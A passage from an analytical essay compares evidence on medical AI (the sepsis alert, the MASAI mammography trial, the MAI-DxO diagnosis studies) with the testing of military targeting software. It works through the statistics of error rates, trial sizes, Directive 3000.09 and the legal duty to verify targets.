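The standard MSTAR test is retrospective, with training and test images from the same collection. The comparison of strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived did measure outcomes, but the two periods differed in many other ways. A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning patients to groups by chance. In a large trial, the two groups end up alike in age, health and even things that nobody thought to record.

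Early research relied almost entirely on old cases. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, covers 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 98% were retrospective, and the median study had 460 patients. Only 77, about one in seven, tested their software on outside data. The median accuracy was 89.4%, but 37% of the studies compared their software with the best existing program, which doesn't show how it performs against doctors.

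*Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2021 review, found that few studies compared software with expert clinicians, and that only some of those tested both on the same images. When the images differ, scores can differ even if doctors and software are equally accurate. Suppose both get 95% of easy scans and 75% of hard ones right. If four-fifths of the software's scans are easy but only half of the doctors' are, the software scores 91% and the doctors score 85%.

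External validation has since become more common. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that tested diagnostic software on both internal and external data. They describe "remarkable accuracy" on hospitals' own data, but call performance with other hospitals, scanners and patients a major barrier to using the software in practice. This is the medical form of distribution shift. The published studies probably make outside performance look better than it is, because a developer whose software failed elsewhere has little reason to publish the result.

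### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, offers a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals use it.

Researchers usually score such programs by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

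Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. An AUC of 0.83 means the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it about five times in six, while 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. A hospital that relied on the best result could have installed an alarm that was useless for its own patients, and hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

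The first version of Epic's sepsis model applied the same formula at every hospital. In November 2022, Epic replaced it with a version that learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version's worst result was about as good as the old version's best. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed, but the improvement is consistent with what happened when engineers retrained Maven on local footage.

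Even so, most alerts were probably wrong, since the researchers found low precision and many alerts. Precision can be low even when the AUC is good if few patients have the condition. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a program has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would be typical of an AUC of about 0.88, only 17% of its alerts will be correct. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the program locally and find ways to silence some alerts. Ratches had warned of the same problem in ground combat.

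Results also depend on how predictions are scored. Epic's program updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and many researchers judge it only by each patient's highest score, while others count every prediction separately. Software that watches drone video can be scored in either way. If it wrongly flags a civilian lorry in 1% of frames, and the errors in different frames are independent, the probability that it flags that lorry at least once in 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors cluster. But a maker could truthfully publish a false-alarm rate of 1% for software that eventually flags a large share of the civilian lorries it watches.

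### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for medical AI comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of 30 external validation studies from 2014 to 2024, found that software working alone had similar AUC and sensitivity to radiologists. Radiologists who used the software were more accurate than those who did not.

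Britain also has a standing record of how well people read mammograms. Radiologists and other trained readers in its screening programme regularly take a test called PERFORMS, in which they mark suspicious areas on mammograms with known answers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with 1,258 human readers on 1,200 of these mammograms, scoring answers both by breast and by the exact spot marked. A program that flags the correct breast because of a harmless shadow gets credit only when scored by breast. Scoring by the exact spot would also catch a program that recognises a tank by the grass around it.

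The MASAI trial tested AI software on women attending Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, with two radiologists, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

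Finding more cancers does not by itself prove a benefit, because some small cancers would never have harmed anyone. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main measure. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, so the screening missed many of them.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
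| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A non-inferiority trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening was no worse than with double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening met that standard. AusDoc and other outlets reported that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but chance could easily explain the difference. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth.

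The trial's other results were clearer. AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers than standard screening, which found 73.8%. The medical reference service epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference, so two equally sensitive methods would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Swedish cancer organisations and the Swedish government, not the software's maker, funded the trial.

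The trial showed that radiologists with the software did less work and found more cancers than those without it, without raising more false alarms. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the result supports using the software with a radiologist and doesn't show how well it would work on its own.

### Hard cases, ordinary cases and real patients

The most striking recent scores come from general diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model through a case step by step, deciding what to ask the patient and which tests to order. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts.

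The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles about real patients, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The consultations were simulated, using a method described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

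EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from *Science*. The last row of the table comes from a separate study, described below, that used a different AI model.

| Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, physicians without reference works | 83% | 22% |
| Hard cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
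| More typical emergency cases, simulated | 80% | 47% |
| Real emergency patients in Boston, from their records | 67% | 55% |

In the 2025 version's best-known comparison, the system scored 80% and general physicians scored 20%, a fourfold advantage. When the researchers made the test fairer by letting physicians consult reference works, as any doctor can at work, the physicians scored 36% and the system's advantage fell to 2.3 times.

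The 36% still does not measure how often doctors are right, because the journal chooses cases that are unusual and confusing. The physicians were also generalists working alone. A hospital would send such a patient to specialists, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. A military equivalent would be scoring one infantry soldier on the hardest pictures from an imagery agency's archive.

The simulation has other weaknesses. When a doctor or the AI ordered a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result. In the 2025 version, a panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, objected to eight, and found none that gave the diagnosis away. The same version used OpenAI's o3 model both to run the best-scoring system and to mark the diagnoses, so the marking could have favoured that system. Microsoft's own physicians independently marked 112 diagnoses,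 half from the system and half from people. They disagreed with o3 on five, and on four of those they thought o3 had been too strict, so there is little sign that the marking was biased towards the system.

Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, since the journal had published most of them before the models existed. The researchers held out the 56 newest cases to check for this. A language model may also be better than a busy doctor at typing requests that another language model understands, an advantage that would disappear at a bedside.

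The Boston study, which *Science* published in April 2026, used real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers graded an OpenAI model at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model scored 67% for a correct or nearly correct diagnosis, against 55% for doctors. The test was retrospective, because the hospital had already treated these patients. The model worked from written information and did not examine anyone.

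The AI outscored physicians in every study, by 47 points on the hard cases with reference works, 33 on the simulated emergencies and 12 on the real ones. Its advantage may shrink as the work becomes more ordinary, but the studies used different systems and different marking, so this is only a hint. The claim that software can diagnose written cases better than a general physician now deserves to be taken seriously.

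It is not yet known whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who independently examine the same patients.

### Where targeting differs

Armies could copy these methods only in part, because medicine has several advantages that war lacks.

| | Medicine | Targeting |
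|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A biopsy, or what happens to the patient later | Often only the images that led to the strike |
| Missed cases | Many come to light when the patient falls ill | Many never come to light |
| Harmless cases | Counted, because every screened woman has a record | Rarely counted |
| Human scores | Regular tests and trials | None published in enough detail to compare |
| Data | Outside researchers can apply for some datasets | Mostly secret |
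| Opponent | None | Changes its methods when the software succeeds |
| Buyers | Many hospitals, each with its own records | One army, which also runs the programme |

The uneven results of Epic's first model became known because hospitals that had not built it could run it on their own patients and publish their findings. An army that buys targeting software usually holds the only records of how it performed, and even those records are incomplete because of missing ground truth.

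Epic's sepsis program ranged from useless to good depending on the hospital, even though it worked on real hospital data and faced no enemy. War adds deception and removes most of the checks, so an untested military figure deserves less confidence than an untested medical one. But we can't infer from the medical results what share of military claims will fail. Recognising a tank in a clear photograph is easier than predicting sepsis, and software trained on a million frames of one front line may do very well there.

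A lack of proof doesn't mean that software doesn't work. Ten years before MASAI, no trial had shown that AI could safely take over part of a radiologist's work, and MASAI showed that it could. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the technology went from proof of concept to randomised trials in a decade. Some untested claims about targeting may also be true.

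The MASAI trial established its claim for one program, in one country, on one task, with a radiologist reading every image. Heller's proposal to certify a weapon before battle and then leave it alone would need evidence about how the machine performs by itself, which the trial did not provide. The Microsoft scores compare a machine alone with people alone, but the published results include no score for a physician using the system, so they lack the comparison needed for the argument about human control.

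An army could use some of this method without randomising strikes or putting anyone at risk. It could take stored video from an area that investigators later reached on the ground, and randomly assign analysts to review it with or without the software. It would then learn how often each group flagged civilians as targets.

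## How much testing would be enough, and who must prove what

An army running such a trial on stored video would first have to decide how many cases to include. The number depends on how rare the errors are and how similar the cases are.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose software makes no errors in *n* independent trials. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a program that rarely errs will often get through a short test without a mistake. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, of about

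highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ *n*

So 300 clean trials support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, the software needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten of its flags to be right. Before an army could rely on that rate, the software would have to examine roughly 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

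Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% takes more trials if the software makes mistakes, about 475 with one mistake and 630 with two. Short tests also fail many good systems, since software with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. Testers therefore have to fix the number of trials beforehand, or a maker could keep restarting the test until the software passed by luck.

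Comparing two error rates takes many more trials. The usual formula for the number needed on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 3% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 trials each for the software and for people. For rates of 0.3% and 0.5%, each group would need about 15,600.

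Showing that software is no worse than people can be even harder. Senator Slotkin's proposed waiver would have applied if the software's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. No test can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so such a rule needs a margin. If the software and the operators both have a true error rate of 5% and the margin is one percentage point, the same formula, with the margin as the difference, gives about 7,450 trials for each.

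Testers can save some of this effort by showing people and software the same images. Suppose both are wrong on 2% of the images, only the software on another 1%, and only the people on another 3%. The error rates are again 3% for the software and 5% for the people, but about 780 shared images would be enough.

### Images from the same pass

Apart from the last one, these figures assume that one error tells the testers nothing about the next, and even shared images have to be independent of one another. Twenty frames from one drone pass break that assumption, because they show the same vehicles in the same light. Testers correct for this by multiplying the number of images by

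1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of images in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within it. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the software is always right about the whole group or wrong about all of it. With 20 images per pass and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The 300 clean trials become 3,150 images from 158 passes, and the 1,500 trials on each side become 15,750 images from nearly 800 passes.

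Filming for longer hardly helps, because at that correlation a pass of 20 images is equivalent to 1.9 independent trials and a pass of 200 images to 2.0.

For example, Alblas and colleagues describe a European research project called STORE, which filmed military and civilian vehicles at an army site in France and a testing facility in Norway, in conditions that included snow and rain. They used 1,813 pictures taken from 80 of the videos. If the correlation within each video were 0.5, those pictures would be equivalent to about 150 independent trials, and even a perfect score would support only the claim that the error rate is below 2% at those two sites.

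An army that wants "below 1%" separately in each of ten combinations of terrain and season needs ten times as many trials. Alblas and colleagues accept that nobody can test an image classifier on every possible input, so they want to find the conditions in which it fails. They judge that their tool for grouping test pictures could speed up this search but is not ready to do it unaided. Such a tool could show testers which conditions to test, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed in each.

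Each software update also restarts part of the count, because 300 clean trials of the old version are evidence about a program the army no longer uses. Testers can run both versions on the same stored images, and much of the old record may carry over if the developers have never seen those images. But armies usually retrain software because conditions have changed, and the old record includes no trials in the new conditions. If none of the old record carried over, four updates a year would take about 630 new passes for each condition.

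### A fair comparison of people and machines

A fair test would give the same cases to analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software. A test that left out the third group could not settle the argument about human control.

The analysts and the software should see the same scenes, with the same maps and intelligence reports, and have as much time as they would on operations. An analyst who has read the morning's reports is doing a different task from software that receives one still picture. The test also needs many analysts. The three who searched south-eastern China found between 75% and 94% of the missile sites, so a test with only one analyst, even on 1,500 images, would mostly measure that person's skill.

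Testers should state how much weight they will give each kind of error before they see any results. Suppose crews wrongly flag 8 civilian vehicles and miss 30 military ones, while software wrongly flags 12 and misses 10. The crews do better if one false flag counts for more than five misses, and the software does better if it counts for less, so anyone who chose the weight after seeing these results could decide which did better.

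The correct answer for each case has to come from someone who did not rely on the crews' or the software's judgement. The testers should also hide some conditions, such as the terrain and the share of vehicles that are military, from both sides until the day of the test. Otherwise developers can set the software's threshold to suit the test, and analysts can guess how many targets to expect.

An opposing team should try to deceive both sides, by provoking wrong strikes as well as by hiding. It should have the same budget against each side and see the results every evening so that it can change its tricks. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could then lose access to bases in the country where the incident happened.

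### Ranges, silent running and ground checks

Armies have three practical ways to gather such evidence. Each has a different gap.

| Method | What it supplies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented range, where testers place and track every vehicle and actor | Exact ground truth | Real towns and crowds, a real enemy, and places unlike the range |
| Silent running, where software watches live video and the crew never sees its answers | Real weather, enemies and base rates, at no risk to anyone | What each object was, and how crews behave once they see the answers |
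| Random ground checks after strikes | The truth about real strikes | Everything the army did not strike, and sites that investigators cannot reach |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to plan an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. It also gave them 120 days to propose standard ways of testing AI, parts of which may stay classified. Testers could run almost all of the fair comparison on such a range, but software trained on footage from the range might recognise its roads and trees.

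If the only question is whether a vehicle is military, then whenever the crew and the software disagree during silent running, exactly one of them is right. Investigators therefore need to examine only the disagreements to learn which made fewer mistakes. Suppose the two disagree about 200 of 10,000 vehicles, and investigators find that the software was right about 120 and the crew about 80. The software made 40 fewer mistakes than the crew, whatever the truth about the other 9,800. Investigators would still not know how often either was wrong, because both may have misjudged many of the vehicles they agreed on. The 200 are also likely to be the hardest to identify, and the enemy has no reason to adapt to software that is not yet guiding weapons.

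Ground checks work best if the army picks the strikes to check at random, before anyone knows how they turned out. If investigators check 100 strikes and find that 90 hit the right target, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. If they cannot reach 20 of the 100 sites, the result is uncertain by a further 20 points, however carefully they examine the rest.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

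The main American rule on testing such weapons is a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The policy does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike, but designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

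Before the military fields a weapon of this kind, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must review it again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the expected countermeasures change substantially. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says a system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning.

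These requirements are sensible and cover most of what a fair test would need, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for establishing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". People could still disagree about whether 300 error-free trials, or even 3,000, meet this standard. The directive also doesn't require anyone to compare the weapon with people.

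The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it seems not to cover software such as Maven Smart System, which proposes targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

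It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) reported that no part of the department had triggered the full process in the ten years since the policy began. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons.

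On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 text stands until a new version cancels it. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but Gallego fears that a rushed revision will shorten the testing. The White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Congress may settle part of the matter by law, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate's draft as having an uncertain path to final passage.

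### What the duty to verify demands

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that was checked.

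An error rate mainly helps in judging reliability, which is not enough because the duty applies to each object. As Sari points out, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

The law does not require attackers to be certain that a target is military. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, they rejected a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military, because they thought this unrealistic. States have since set different standards for how sure an attacker must be. Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", while the United States asks for an honest belief that goes beyond "mere speculation".

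Norway's test is the easiest to apply to software. In the earlier example, the same program had a precision of 84% where one vehicle in ten was military and 32% where one in a hundred was. If its flag were the only evidence, an attack would pass Norway's test in the first setting and fail it in the second. Sari thinks any fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it means the law gives engineers no fixed pass mark.

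Sari also asks who verifies the targets when a weapon finds them itself. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. People decide before launch which radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, and the drone then does the matching and attacks on its own. Its task is simple because the hostile signal it looks for is also what makes the object a target.

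Sari then imagines a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with learned image recognition. The imagined weapon would search for several kinds of vehicle and choose among them, recognising targets by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. The shortcut problem therefore matters legally, because the weapon's reliability would depend on how closely the two sets of features match.

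Because the duty applies to the actual target, Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that will choose its target later. The Red Cross instead holds that people must make the legal assessment at activation, for every strike the weapon might make in the area and period in which it operates. Sari's view fits better with Heller's idea of certifying weapons before battle, because the software could do part of the verifying. But the certificate would then have to show how often the software errs in the conditions of the actual attack.

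The attacker also has to weigh the expected harm to bystanders, and Sari argues that this too is possible only once there is a specific target. One way to comply is to program the weapon to break off the attack when it detects civilians nearby. Testers would then have to measure another error rate, the share of civilians that the weapon fails to detect.

The word "feasible" can also support using machines. Sari reads it as requiring attackers to use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information. If tests showed that software caught mistakes that analysts missed, an army that had the software might be obliged to use it as a check, but it would not be obliged to remove the analysts.

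### Who has to prove what

No public comparison of current software and soldiers exists on the scale described above, so somebody has to decide what to conclude from the lack of evidence. Anyone who says that either machines or people identify targets better needs evidence. Some supporters of human control make neither claim, because their case depends on dignity or on who is accountable for a death.

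An army has to use some method of identifying targets while the argument continues. One view is that missing evidence should count against the machine. Its maker and buyer hold the data and can run the tests, unlike the people who might be killed by mistake. Medicine similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new treatment. A software flaw is also present in every copy, so a thousand drones could make the same mistake on the same day, whereas crews' mistakes are more scattered. And weapons are hard to withdraw once fielded. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that programmes gain political backers and that armed forces come to depend on them, which is one reason it wants companies to supply proof before they win a contract.

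The opposing view is that missing evidence should count equally against software and human crews. Crews have not passed a test of 1,500 cases either, and investigations of real strikes have found repeated misidentification, so keeping people in charge also has victims. If the software is better, each month of testing leads to deaths it could have prevented, and a standard that only machines must meet could keep the worse performer in use.

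Both views are partly right, and an invented example shows where they differ. An army carries out 1,000 strikes a year, and its crews hit the wrong target in 50. Untested software would be equally likely to hit the wrong target in 30 or in 90 of those strikes.

| Choice | If the software is better | If the software is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the software at once | 30 wrong strikes a year | 90 | 60 |
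| Keep the crews | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test beside the crews for a year, then use the better one | 50, then 30 | 50, then 50 | 50, then 40 |

Testing first is the best choice here in the long run. But if the software could be wrong only 30 or 50 times, switching at once would average 40 wrong strikes, ten fewer than spending the year on testing. The equal-burden view is therefore strongest when there is already a known limit on how bad the software could be. Usually only testing can establish that limit, which is a good reason to ask for tests first.

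The table also overstates what an army loses by waiting, because it leaves out crews who use the software, which a rule on human control would allow. An army that waits loses only the advantage of the software alone over a person working with it, and the person with the software may do better.

### Narrow tasks and general claims

The evidence may already be good enough for some narrow tasks. The Phalanx, a gun on American ships since 1980, finds and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. These missiles stand out by their speed and course, and testers can fly target drones at the gun and record the results. Few harmless objects move like missiles, so testers can include most of them in the trials. They have to include airliners, since the cruiser Vincennes shot one down during a naval battle.

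Human reviewers also have too little time to catch a machine's mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants American law to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with an exemption for urgent defence. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender and mainly checked whether the target was male, so five seconds would add little even where the exemption doesn't apply.

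A good record with these older systems is not automatically evidence that newer ones will perform well. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the older systems follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, while a neural network's rules emerge from its training. A learned system controlling the same gun would need its own tests.

Warships at sea are a plausible next case. They are large, and each navy has a limited number. Most big merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, so in peacetime testers could run the software on thousands of civilian ships whose identity they know. That could supply the 3,000 independent trials without a false alarm needed to support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The test would not cover fishing boats without transmitters, or an enemy who hid weapons on a cargo ship. Katrina Manson reports that Maven's accuracy at sea is still lower than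 anyone wants, so the software may not pass such a test yet.

Success with missiles or warships would be weak evidence for the general claim that machines identify targets better than people. Ten kinds of target in ten kinds of surroundings make 100 combinations. If each combination needed 1,500 trials of the software and 1,500 human judgements, proving the claim for all of them would take 150,000 of each.

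Identifying people is the hardest case, partly because it takes so many trials. To wrongly flag fewer than 100 people in a city of a million civilians, software would need a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 trials without a false alarm, on people whose status had been independently established. Testers could use actors on a range to check whether software notices a soldier raising his hands, because they would know who had surrendered, but they can't stage secret membership of an armed group in the same way. Unless captured records or later interviews reveal who the members were, testers can't score either the software or the analysts, however many cases they collect.
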